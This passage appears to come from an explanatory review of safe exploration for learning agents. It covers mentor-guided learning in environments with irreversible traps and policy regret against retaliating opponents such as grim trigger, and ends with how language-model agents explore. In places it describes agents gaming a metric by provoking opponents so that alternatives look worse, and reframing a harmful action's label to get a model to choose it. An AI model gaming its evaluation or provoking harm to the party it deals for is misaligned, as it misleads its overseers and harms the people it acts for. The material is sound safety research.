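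In general, this is impossible. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, either of two actions may be right, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has no advice on at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, which the mentor would have avoided with certainty. Examples like this exist for any algorithm that asks in a vanishing share of rounds, and its regret on them approaches the maximum of 1.

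The positive result needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that an ordinary learner could learn if no mistake were catastrophic. The other, called local generalization, is that advice carries over between similar situations. If the mentor's action in situation *x′* is the agent's guide in situation *x*, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action in *x* by at most

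$$L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert,$$

which is a constant times the distance between the situations. The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of candidate policies and shifts weight towards those that agree with the mentor's answers. It normally follows one of these policies. It asks at random from time to time, and it also asks whenever the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. The weighting limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each one can be.

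### When the mentor's path and the agent's path diverge

The 2024 model judges the agent only on the situations it meets. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the approach to Markov decision processes with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They define regret as the difference in total reward between the mentor and the agent when each runs separately from the same starting point. If the agent falls into a trap that the mentor would have avoided, the lost reward counts as regret in every later round. With payoffs divided by 5, an agent that provokes grim trigger earns 0.4 less per round than a buyer who would not have provoked it. R-max and Mentee can make the same mistake and still meet their guarantees.

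The proof builds on the earlier result. An algorithm that keeps the total risk of catastrophe below *R* over *T* rounds rarely leaves the mentor's path, and leaving it can lose at most about *T* rewards. Regret is therefore at most (*T* + 1)*R*, which grows more slowly than *T* if *R* shrinks towards zero. For states described by *n* numbers, the final bounds on both regret and the number of questions are on the order of

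$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

ignoring logarithms and other factors. In the 2024 paper, the bound on questions grows as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)), and total regret shrinks as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)). The table shows what these rates imply over a million rounds.

| Numbers describing the situation | Share of rounds with a question, 2024 rate | Share of rounds with a question, 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
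| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

Plaut and colleagues call their 2025 bounds "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large. The agent learns only by asking questions, so its questions have to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that records of the mentor's past decisions would help considerably.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a regret bound for environments with traps, but only with finitely many states and hypotheses. The agent draws a hypothesis at random and follows the best policy for it for a while, as in Thompson sampling. It takes an action only if the mentor might also take that action under every hypothesis the agent hasn't ruled out. Otherwise it delegates, which means it lets the mentor choose. If the mentor never enters a trap and takes the best long-run action with at least some small probability, the agent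 approaches the best possible performance and not just the mentor's. When the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10,000 rounds, regret is on the order of 1,000 and the number of delegations is on the order of 10, leaving out factors that grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

### Whether the opponent fits into the state

These guarantees also hold against an opponent that behaves like a fixed part of the environment, as grim trigger and tit-for-tat do. The 2025 theorem allows the next state to depend on chance, the current state and the agent's action, but the rule that determines the next state must not change.

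The problem is harder when the supplier has a longer memory. Suppose each round adds two numbers to the record, such as the length of a payment delay and the price the supplier then charged. Describing a supplier that reacts to the last round takes *n* = 2, and describing one that reacts to the last five rounds takes *n* = 10. According to the table, this increase in *n* raises the share of rounds with a question from 10% to 53%. If the supplier is itself learning, or its owner decides to get tougher, no fixed rule connects one state to the next and the theorem doesn't apply.

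Mentee and related pessimistic agents allow the environment to depend on the entire history, so they can represent any opponent that a computer program could simulate. But their reward guarantees compare the agent with its mentor starting from whatever situation the agent has reached. The 2024 model also lets an adversary choose each situation in response to everything so far, but it compares the agent with a mentor who faces the same situations, including any hostility the agent provoked. None of these results combines a fully adaptive opponent with a comparison that counts the lost relationship against the agent.

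A related result suggests that this gap may be hard to close. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games in which an assistant has to work out a person's preferences from what the person does. If nature is an adversary that adapts to the two players' behaviour, then in some of these games every learner loses an average of at least 1/6 per round when the person has two actions, and this minimum is higher when the person has more. The paper therefore assumes an adversary that doesn't adapt. The person in these games isn't a mentor who takes over, so the theorem doesn't rule out a better result for mentored agents.

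An opponent can also exploit the condition that the mentor's policy be learnable. Suppose the buyer's rule is to accept any price increase up to some limit. Such threshold rules are easy to learn if the increases are spread out by chance. But a supplier that picks each increase deliberately can force any number of mistakes by always choosing a value between the highest increase the agent knows to be acceptable and the lowest it knows to be too high. Threshold rules have a finite VC dimension, which is enough for the theorems when chance spreads out the situations. Against a deliberate opponent, the relevant measure is the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite for these rules. Plaut and colleagues show that some sets of policies with this problem are still manageable, but leave the general question open.

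### What the mentor has to know

In the Mentee experiment, the mentor knew the location of every trap. The equivalent with a strategic opponent is knowing its red lines, which it may have reasons to hide or misstate. But the mentor doesn't need to recognize every provocation. Cohen and colleagues point out that people often avoid dangerous sequences of actions because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, even if they couldn't identify them as dangerous. A buyer who has always paid on time is a safe mentor, even if the buyer has never thought about how the supplier would respond to a late payment.

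Kosoy's conditions require more of the mentor. Against grim trigger, the mentor must never defect while the supplier still trusts the company. Against an unconditional cooperator, the best long-run action is to defect, so the mentor must defect at least occasionally. To meet both conditions, the mentor has to know which supplier it is dealing with, which is what the agent was trying to find out.

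A mentor who knows too little may be no help. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) analyses a defending agent that can ask a person before it acts against an adversary. If the person answers at random, asking is never better than acting alone, and the two are equally good only when the agent is as uncertain as possible about the payoffs.

Even a well-informed mentor's advice may not transfer correctly to a new situation. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a doctor reading X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, they argue, a good description of the situation would treat the two spots as very different. Similarly, if a supplier cancels on the seventh day of a delay, the agent needs a measure of similarity that puts day six and day seven far apart, and it's unclear how it could get one without already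 knowing the cutoff. A change in the supplier's attitude is even harder to detect. If a new owner sends the same invoices as the old one, the situation looks familiar and the agent doesn't ask the mentor.

### Whether there is time to ask

In these models, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. That is realistic for weekly orders. At Mentee's rate of 6.7%, a program with one order a week would consult the buyer three or four times a year, while a program that trades once a second would ask nearly 5,800 questions a day. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) addresses this burden for language-model agents, which learn to consult a human expert only when they need to.

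Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider what an agent can do when no mentor is available. In each round, their agent either abstains, which always yields 0, or follows a policy that works well in familiar situations but could cause unlimited harm elsewhere. It first tries the policy in situations close to the ones it knows. Liaw and Plaut prove that its average regret per round goes to zero if situations keep coming from the same distribution. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve this if every situation is far from familiar. Abstaining gives the agent no information, so it would have to risk catastrophe to find out whether the policy is safe.

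The method depends on a harmless way of doing nothing, which is often missing in dealings with another party. The Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, has none. A purchasing program that suspends a payment while it waits for the buyer's advice is already paying late, and the supplier may retaliate. The company can avoid this by making on-time payment the default, but it has to know beforehand that paying on time is safe.

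### The peace that the mentor never tried

An agent that avoids everything its mentor has avoided also misses opportunities. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it can't take some harmless actions, such as paying late when the supplier would never retaliate.

The more serious loss is often a conflict that nobody tries to end. Suppose the company and its supplier have been punishing each other for years, and the mentor defects in every round. The agent assigns a 90% probability to the supplier playing tit-for-tat and 10% to it always defecting. Cooperating for two rounds, and continuing only if the supplier responds, is worth 57 in the first case and about 18 in the second, or 53 on average. Continuing the conflict is worth 20. With β at 95%, Cohen and Hutter's agent has to keep both possibilities on its list, so it compares a worst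 case of 18 with a certain 20 and keeps defecting. It also has no reason to ask the mentor, because it expects the mentor to defect and earn the same 20.

Mentee would offer peace here because it maximizes expected reward when it acts alone. For the same reason, it defects against a trusting supplier when it assigns grim trigger a low probability. Taking away its freedom to maximize expected reward prevents the defection, but it also prevents the peace offer unless the designers specify which untried moves are conciliatory.

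Ebtekar and Cohen suggest adding more capable or more adventurous mentors, whose safety would then need checking. A company could let an experienced negotiator take over occasionally, and the agent could learn from any resulting truce. The negotiator might also try a late payment, but if the supplier plays grim trigger, the company loses the same 36 points whoever decided to pay late. Moving the experiment from the agent to a mentor reduces the risk only if the mentor knows more about the supplier or can repair the damage in ways the agent can't, for example by apologizing in person.

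## Whether the opponent's punishment ends

If a supplier plays grim trigger, a late payment does the company as much harm when a mentor makes it as when an optimistic program does. If the supplier plays tit-for-tat, a late payment does little harm whoever makes it. Much of the disagreement between the views described so far comes from different assumptions about the opponent. The case for optimism usually assumes an opponent that soon cooperates again or wasn't cooperating to begin with, while the case against it assumes one that never forgives. Theorists have worked out what a learner can achieve in each situation, and have shown that punishment must end within a limited time, not just eventually.

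### Two ways to measure a loss

Suppose a learner takes the actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$. Its payoff in round *t* is $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$, which depends on earlier actions because the opponent may have reacted to them. External regret compares the learner with the best fixed action, holding the opponent's moves as they were:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) - u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big].$$

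Policy regret, which Arora and colleagues introduced in 2012, also counts how the opponent would have responded if the learner had taken that action from the start:

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(a,\dots,a) - u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big].$$

The two measures rank learners in opposite orders when the opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma plays grim trigger. The table shows 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs and no discounting.

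| Learner | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1,004 | 0 | 1,996 |

The constant defector has lost two-thirds of what it could have earned, but its external regret is zero because defecting was the best reply to each move the opponent actually made. The constant cooperator earned as much as any fixed action could, but external regret compares its earnings with what defecting would have earned if grim trigger never punished it.

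Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can even reduce its external regret by provoking the opponent. They write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose some action always makes the opponent impose the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the learner does in that round. A learner that repeats this action does badly, but so does every alternative it is compared with.

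*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proved that a learner sometimes cannot keep both policy regret and external regret low. In its example, a player whose last two actions were the same gets 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. A player whose last two actions differed gets 0 whatever it does. Always repeating one action earns about 500 over 1,000 rounds, the most that any fixed action can earn, but has an external regret of about 500, because switching would have earned twice as much in each round taken alone. Alternating between two actions earns almost nothing, but its external regret is close to zero because no other choice would have helped once the last two actions differed.

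So low external regret, which Exp3 and many other algorithms guarantee, does not ensure that a learner does well against an opponent that retaliates. The relevant question is when a learner can have low policy regret.

### When the first move decides everything

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*, against an opponent with unlimited memory. For any learner, let *p* be the probability that its first action is some particular action *y*. The adversary imposes no loss in round one, then a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was *y*, and no loss otherwise. The learner's expected loss over *T* rounds is *p*(*T* − 1). Playing any other fixed action throughout would have led to no loss, so the policy regret is also *p*(*T* − 1), which grows in proportion to *T*. With two actions, the adversary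 can choose *y* to be the one the learner is more likely to start with, so *p* is at least 1/2. The learner's external regret is zero throughout, because its actions after round one don't affect its losses.

The proof applies to every learner. A cautious learner does no better than an optimistic one, because the adversary may punish the cautious action. The same difficulty arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if the learner knows that defecting is the move that might provoke punishment, as long as the opponent could be either grim trigger or an unconditional cooperator.

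Suppose the learner first defects after *N* rounds of cooperation. Grim trigger and the unconditional cooperator behave identically until then. Against grim trigger, the learner gives up about 2(*T* − *N*) points compared with cooperating throughout. Against the unconditional cooperator, it gives up at least 2*N* points compared with defecting throughout. These losses add up to at least about 2*T*, so at least one of them is about *T* or more, whatever *N* is. A learner that never defects has no policy regret against grim trigger and the maximum against the unconditional cooperator. The impossibility theorem therefore shows that a learner can't make up for missing knowledge about the opponent by choosing a better exploration rule, and it doesn't favour caution over optimism.

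### Opponents that forget

The learner's situation is better if the opponent is *m*-memory-bounded, meaning that its responses depend only on the learner's current move and the previous *m*. Arora and colleagues give a general method in which the learner divides the game into blocks of τ rounds, where τ is larger than *m*, and repeats one action throughout each block. It then passes the block's average result to an ordinary bandit algorithm such as Exp3, as if the block were a single round.

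Tit-for-tat shows why this works. A learner that alternates between defecting and cooperating every round earns 5 each time it defects and 0 each time it cooperates, so defecting looks far better. If it alternates in blocks of ten rounds, a block of defection earns 5 once and then 1 nine times, or 1.4 per round. A block of cooperation earns 0 once and then 3 nine times, or 2.7 per round. Only the first round of each block depends on the previous block. After that, tit-for-tat behaves as if the learner had always played the current action, and policy regret compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned in that case.

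If the ordinary algorithm has external regret of at most *R*(*J*) over *J* rounds, the policy regret of the version with blocks is at most

$$\tau\, R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term is what the bandit algorithm loses while learning, multiplied by the block length. The second covers the *m* rounds at the start of each block when the opponent is still reacting to the previous block. Longer blocks reduce the second term but increase the first, because they leave fewer blocks to learn from. Exp3's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the best block length is on the order of *T*^(1/3), which gives policy regret on the order of *T*^(2/3).

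With two actions, a memory of one round and payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound works out as follows.

| Rounds | Block length | Bound on policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 520 (ten years of weekly orders) | 4 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 47 | 0.04 |

A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat loses 0.4 per round on this scale. The bound is therefore uninformative for ten years of weekly orders, and becomes useful only for programs that interact much more often. Ofer Dekel and others proved in 2014 that no bandit algorithm can improve on the *T*^(2/3) rate in general. Their proof uses an adversary that reacts to the past only by penalizing the learner for switching actions.

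The learner doesn't need to know *m*, but the guarantee weakens as *m* grows. It no longer holds if the opponent remembers for longer than a block. Holding an action for longer doesn't help against grim trigger, which keeps defecting however long the learner cooperates.

### Forgiveness that takes longer and longer

A limited memory is only one reason why punishment might end. Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo proposed a broader condition in the early 2000s, which they called flexibility. As Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, state it, an opponent is flexible if each strategy *e* that the learner is considering has a long-run value $\mu_e$, and if following *e* for *s* rounds gives an average payoff that differs from $\mu_e$ by at most

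$$c\,s^{-r}$$

in expectation, for some constants *c* and *r* > 1/4. This must hold *whatever happened before*. Tit-for-tat is flexible, because *s* rounds of constant cooperation or constant defection average within 4/*s* of 3 or 1, whatever came before them. Grim trigger is not, because cooperating is worth 3 per round before the first defection and 0 after it.

A learner can safely experiment against flexible opponents. De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm tries each strategy for longer and longer periods, and its long-run average payoff is at least as good as that of the best strategy on its list. This is the clearest theoretical support for exploring against an opponent that reacts.

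Flexibility also excludes some harmless partners. Suppose a learner and its partner earn 2 each when they choose the same one of two conventions and 0 when they don't. The partner uses fictitious play, which means it chooses the best reply to the learner's entire record. If the learner has followed the first convention for 1,000 rounds and then switches to the second, the partner takes another 1,000 rounds to follow. A trial of 500 rounds would earn nothing and suggest that the second convention is worthless, although it would eventually earn each player 2 per round. The delay occurs because the partner weighs all past rounds, not because it is punishing the learner, so the longer the two have played, the longer a fair trial has to be. Similarly, a supplier that judges customers by the share of invoices they have ever paid on time would be slow to respond when a late payer became prompt.

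Loftin and Oliehoek ask what a learner can do without flexibility. They start with two partners who never stop punishing once they begin, in a game whose payoffs the learner, Alice, knows in advance.

| | Bob plays 1 | Bob plays 2 | Bob plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays 1** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Alice plays 2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible Bob plays 1 as long as Alice does, and switches to 3 forever if she ever plays 2. The other plays 2 as long as Alice does, and switches to 3 forever if she ever plays 1. Alice could earn 2 per round against either of them if she knew which one she faced. But her first move makes one of them switch to 3 forever, so the best she can guarantee against both is an average of 3/2, by tossing a coin and staying with the result. Loftin and Oliehoek concede that such triggers may look unrealistic between partners. But they think it reasonable to imagine a partner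 that falls back on a safe but inferior strategy when the other player's first moves are unexpected.

Their main theorem removes the permanent grudge. They call a partner *open-ended* if the long-run value of each strategy stays the same whatever has happened. However badly Alice has behaved, if she commits to a strategy from now on, she will eventually get its full value. Every flexible partner is open-ended, and so is a partner who uses fictitious play in a fully cooperative game. The theorem concerns a game in which both players choose one of *N* options, and Alice gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For any learning algorithm Alice might use, there is an open-ended Bob against whom her long-run average falls short of the best fixed option by at least

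$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right)^2,$$

where δ can be as small as one likes. Leaving δ out, this is 0.06 with three options, 0.32 with ten and 0.48 with a hundred.

Bob does this by steadily increasing how long Alice must stay with one option before his behaviour settles. She must either keep exploring, and never stay long enough to see what an option is really worth, or commit to one without knowing its worth.

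Suppose a supplier responds to a customer's first late payment with two rounds of punishment, to the second with four, to the third with eight, and so on. Each punishment ends, and a customer who stops paying late will always regain full trust. But twelve late payments lead to 8,190 rounds of punishment, so a learner that tries paying late only twelve times in 10,000 rounds still spends most of the game being punished. A learner that plans to keep exploring therefore needs to know both whether the opponent forgives and whether the time to forgiveness stays bounded as offences accumulate.

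### Two results from June 2026

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) shows how well an optimistic learner can do against an opponent that forgets. The learner plays a sequence of episodes and sees only part of the game's state. The opponent's behaviour in each episode depends on the policies that the learner used in that episode and the *m* − 1 before it. The opponent can punish the learner until the end of an episode, but its reaction to a policy can last for at most *m* − 1 later episodes.

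Like other optimistic algorithms, the algorithm chooses the best policy for the most favourable plausible model of the game and the opponent. It then keeps this policy for many episodes, ignoring the first *m* − 1 to give the opponent time to adjust and learning from the rest. The maximum number of learning episodes per policy doubles each time, which keeps planned changes of policy rare. In a million episodes, at most 20 policies can reach that maximum, so with *m* = 10 their adjustment periods take at most 180 episodes.

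Long commitments are risky for an optimistic algorithm, because it favors policies whose consequences are least certain. Arora proves that, without a safeguard, a single policy chosen on poor information can run for a constant fraction of the game. The algorithm therefore checks after every learning episode whether the data still fit the model that justified the policy, and drops the policy once they clearly don't. With this test, policy regret over *T* episodes grows on the order of √*T*, apart from logarithmic factors and quantities that depend on the game. No algorithm can improve on this rate, even against an opponent that never reacts.

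The rate is better than the *T*^(2/3) of the 2012 result because the opponent here follows one fixed rule, which the learner can model, while losses in the earlier setting could change arbitrarily over time. Arora also assumes that the opponent's behaviour changes only slightly when the learner's policy changes slightly. This excludes a supplier that treats a 0.1% chance of late payment very differently from a policy of never paying late. The learner's set of models must also include a correct model of the opponent. Under these assumptions, the result is a strong argument for optimism, because it allows for retaliation and counts the full loss that retaliation causes.

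*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines repeated policy regret, which compares a learner with strategies that react to the history of play, and not just with fixed actions. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have low repeated policy regret, although their external regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. The paper proves that a learner can't keep repeated policy regret low in general unless its opponents have imperfect recall, meaning that they forget some of the history of play.

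They also explain why a short memory may not be enough. A player that remembers only the last round can still preserve older events by encoding them in its own moves. Grim trigger does this, since its own defection in the last round is enough to make it defect again. Liu and colleagues therefore require memory to fade. If two histories end with the same *L* rounds, then whatever came before may change the probability of any action by a factor of at most

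$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{L+1}},$$

where γ, which is not the discount factor here, measures how slowly memory fades. With γ at 0.5 and five identical rounds, the factor is about 1.016.

Their guarantees cover a narrower range of opponents than this suggests. One algorithm controls a simpler form of regret, in which the learner considers deviating in only one round at a time. With two players, it requires γ to be at most 1/8. The condition also applies when *L* is zero, so the opponent can hardly retaliate. If it defects 10% of the time against a friendly learner, it may defect at most about 11% of the time against one that has always defected.

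A second algorithm works against opponents that react much more strongly, but the opponent must have a bounded memory, change its strategy slowly and take every action with at least some minimum probability. Halving the permitted regret per round requires about sixteen times as many rounds, if the total change in strategies stays the same. A version of grim trigger that looks only at the last round and cooperates by mistake 1% of the time would meet these conditions. If the learner keeps cooperating, such a mistake ends the otherwise permanent punishment after 100 rounds on average.

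### Which opponents are realistic

These theorems cover opponents that forgive, but they don't establish how common such opponents are. Opponents with goals of their own might behave better than an adversary in a proof, and the 2018 paper by Arora and colleagues supports this for one kind of opponent. If both players use algorithms that have low external regret and react only slightly to any few recent moves, as Exp3 does, then both also have low policy regret. But two such learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma both end up defecting. Their policy regret is still low because a few rounds of cooperation would hardly have influenced the other player. These opponents don't keep punishing past moves, but they don't reward cooperation either. Liu and colleagues criticize the assumption that opponents react only slightly, because it excludes those that respond to recent play.

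*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* addresses grim trigger more directly. For two learners who both sometimes act at random, it derives the exact conditions under which mutual grim trigger and mutual win-stay, lose-shift are stable. The table gives these conditions for the case where the recipient of a cooperative move gains four times what the giver loses.

| Share of random moves | Discount factors at which grim trigger is stable | Discount factors at which win-stay, lose-shift is stable |
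|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.250 to 0.999 | above 0.334 |
| 1% | 0.254 to 0.990 | above 0.341 |
| 5% | 0.270 to 0.957 | above 0.376 |
| 10% | 0.292 to 0.926 | above 0.427 |

The upper limit for grim trigger exists because these players remember only one round, so cooperation resumes if both happen to cooperate in the same round. A sufficiently patient player abandons grim trigger because it is worthwhile to keep cooperating until the other player does so by accident.

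The earlier conclusion that exploration undermines permanent punishment therefore doesn't always hold. At a discount factor of 0.95, mutual grim trigger remains stable with 1% or 5% random moves and becomes unstable at about 6%. The paper's simulations, in which learners moved from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift, don't test such a case because they used a discount factor of 0.999 and ended with 1% random moves, where the formulas already rule out grim trigger. A stable rule also isn't necessarily common, since stability means only that two players who already use it won't drift away from it.

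Simulated sellers give a more encouraging example. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) trained pairs of price-setting Q-learners that remembered only the previous round. Without intervention, the two learned to charge about 1.82 each, compared with about 1.47 under competition. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to the high price within a few rounds. The learners settled on this short punishment even though a one-round memory is also enough for grim trigger, which punishes forever. The punisher also loses less profit when the punishment is short.

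This evidence comes only from two copies of one algorithm that had trained together for up to three million rounds. The forced price cut came after training, when each seller had already adapted to the other. A program that meets an unfamiliar supplier has no shared history with it, and a person or a language model may retaliate quite differently from a Q-learner. The result shows that learning can produce retaliation that ends, but not how often this happens among the opponents an agent is likely to meet.

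### How a learner could find out

The most useful evidence about a particular opponent is what it did after someone else provoked it. A company could ask other customers whether the supplier restored normal terms after a late payment, how long this took, and whether it took longer the second time. The last question matters because some opponents are like the supplier with escalating penalties. These records need to be fairly long to be reassuring. Suppose a supplier forgave all 20 late payments on record. If those cases are independent and typical, the chance that it won't forgive the next one could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

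Without such records, the learner needs data from a defection of its own. Sivachandran and Paleja's method for detecting punishment, for example, compares the distribution of an opponent's moves after a defection with the distribution after cooperation, using a distance that is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. The distance is 1 against both tit-for-tat and grim trigger, so the test detects punishment but not whether it ends. A learner could extend the test by returning to cooperation after the defection and comparing the opponent's moves again one round later. The distance would then fall to 0 against tit-for-tat but stay at 1 against grim trigger. But a program that has always paid on time has no record of how the opponent moves after a defection. In Sivachandran and Paleja's simulations, random exploration provided this data.

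Even a deliberate probe can show only that a punishment has ended, not that it will last forever. If the opponent cooperates again, the learner knows that this punishment ended, but not that the next one will. If the opponent is still punishing after 50 rounds, it may stop in round 51, and the same is true after any number of rounds.

If a learner knows its opponent plays either tit-for-tat or grim trigger, the probe isn't worth making, because constant cooperation is the best plan against both. Knowing whether the opponent forgives becomes useful if the learner expects to provoke it anyway, through errors or other experiments.

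Testing whether the opponent forgives is much less risky once a conflict has started, including one the learner caused by accident. A failed peace offer loses only 1 point of discounted payoff, compared with the 36 at risk in a first defection, and a successful one gains 37. Offering peace is therefore worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above about 2.6%.

Whether the punishment ends can also depend on how the learner tries to restore cooperation. An opponent playing win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after a round in which both players made the same move, and defects after a round in which they made different moves. If the learner defects once and then returns to cooperating, the opponent keeps defecting for as long as the learner cooperates, because their moves differ in every round. To end the punishment, the learner has to defect a second time, so that both players defect in the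 same round, and then cooperate. A learner that only tried cooperating immediately after its first defection would wrongly conclude that it was facing grim trigger.

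## Whether today's AI agents explore optimistically

An unforgiving opponent is dangerous only to an agent that provokes it. UCB1 and R-max do that within a few rounds because their formulas require it. Most of the AI agents that companies use today instead rely on a large language model, which reads a description of the situation and writes out what to do next. The model computes no bonus for untried moves unless its developers add one. The second disagreement is about whether it explores optimistically anyway.

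### Exploration in training and in deployment

Developers do most of their reinforcement learning on tasks that restart. A model attempts a maths problem, a program grades the answer, and the model can then try the same problem again. A bad attempt wastes some computing time. Simulated opponents usually restart too, so they can't retaliate for what the model did in an earlier episode.

In deployment, the agent often restarts while the supplier keeps its records. If a purchasing program starts each weekly session with no memory of earlier ones and tries paying late one week, it will have no record the next week of why the supplier has changed its terms.

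Exploration affects the supplier most directly if the developers leave an exploration bonus running. *OLIVIA* (2026) deliberately does this for language-model agents that alternate between reasoning and acting, adding a UCB-style bonus to the predicted reward for each valid action in the current context. If late payment is a valid action and the program has no data on it, the bonus will be large. The designers could leave late payment off the list of valid actions, or choose a small exploration coefficient, which gives more weight to the language model's own initial judgement.

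A model can also keep a policy it learned under a bonus after the bonus is removed, because training changes the model. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) shows that language models can carry exploration habits to new problems. It trained models on bandit problems, some by imitating expert play and some by reinforcement learning. Both methods improved their play, and the models trained by reinforcement learning adapted better to unfamiliar families of bandits. But the new problems still modeled slot machines, so the result doesn't show that these habits extend to dealings with business partners.

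A model might learn to try everything without any bonus if its training tasks are scored only on the best result. In some search tasks, the score is the highest value the model finds in a fixed number of tries, so a bad try only uses up one turn. If the Prisoner's Dilemma were scored this way, the best policy against a cooperator would be to defect at once, because that earns a 5 and later punishment can't lower the maximum. Nobody seems to have measured whether practice on such tasks makes a model more willing to provoke a partner that remembers.

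### Bonuses in language-model training

Researchers have begun to use optimism explicitly in training language models. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) says optimism is needed because rewards are sparse and a model could write a huge number of texts, and it calls optimism in the face of uncertainty the classic principle for such cases.

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) has one of the simplest methods. For each question *x*, it counts how often the model has given each final answer *a* during training. On top of the reward for a correct answer, it adds a constant *c* times

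$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\},$$

where *N(x,a)* is the count. A new answer gets the full bonus of 1, an answer with a count of 4 gets 0.5, and one with a count of 100 gets 0.1. The bonus for simple agents shrinks in the same way, but it guides their choice before they move. Here the model has to produce an unusual answer first, and the bonus then makes the reasoning behind it more likely in future. The method deliberately excludes the final answer itself from this reinforcement, so that the model can't collect bonuses just by writing odd answers.

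Other methods also limit the bonus. *Count Counts* (2025) applies a count-based bonus to the text of the model's reasoning, and filters out isolated spikes and irrelevant material to prevent aimless exploration. *CDE* (2025) rewards answers to which the model assigns low probability, but caps this bonus at a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward. If the fraction is one third, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 0.33 extra.

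These bonuses reward unusual ways of solving maths problems, where there is no opponent to retaliate. They may make a model more inventive without making it any more likely to risk provoking a supplier, or they may teach it a general preference for untried actions. No published study appears to have compared how often models provoke another party after training with and without such a bonus.

### Too little exploration, or too much

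In most tests without an exploration bonus, language models explore less than they should. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) gave models bandit problems with and without an instruction to explore. Without the instruction, the models often settled early on an inferior arm.

JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, found the same in search tasks designed to reward persistence. In one task, some branches of a hidden tree look good at first and then stop improving, while better branches start badly. With 36 queries, the best node GPT-5 found was worth 58% of the maximum on average. A rule a few lines long reached 94% by picking nodes at random but favouring those below high-scoring ones. Models tended to follow whichever branch they had entered to its end. Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs improved the results, although JafariRaviz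 and colleagues prove that splitting can't help a player who already searches optimally.

*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with UCB1. The experiments used three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. The simplest version had no noise, so trying an arm once revealed its reward. Only the arms' names varied. They were either random strings or the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", with the labels in the right order or with the top and bottom swapped. The table shows regret on a scale from 0, for always choosing the best arm, to 1, for always choosing the worst.

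| Player | Random names | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

When the arms had random names, two of the three models did about as well as UCB1. When the names were meaningful, Qwen and OLMo largely chose arms by name without testing whether the names were accurate. Each condition had only ten runs, but the differences are very large. Adding a warning about misleading labels and the words "Make sure to explore" to the prompt made the models try clearly more arms.

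The name of an action makes no difference to UCB1. A language model's training text includes a lot about what happens to firms that don't pay their bills, so the model may never choose an action called "pay late". This is a kind of prior knowledge about retaliation that the optimistic algorithms lack. It is also fragile, since calling the same action "optimize payment timing" might make the model more likely to choose it.

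Austin and colleagues also found that the models explored much more when rewards were negative, even when the differences between the arms were the same. Gemini showed this effect only in one of the harder conditions. A purchasing program might therefore experiment more if its results are reported as costs rather than profits.

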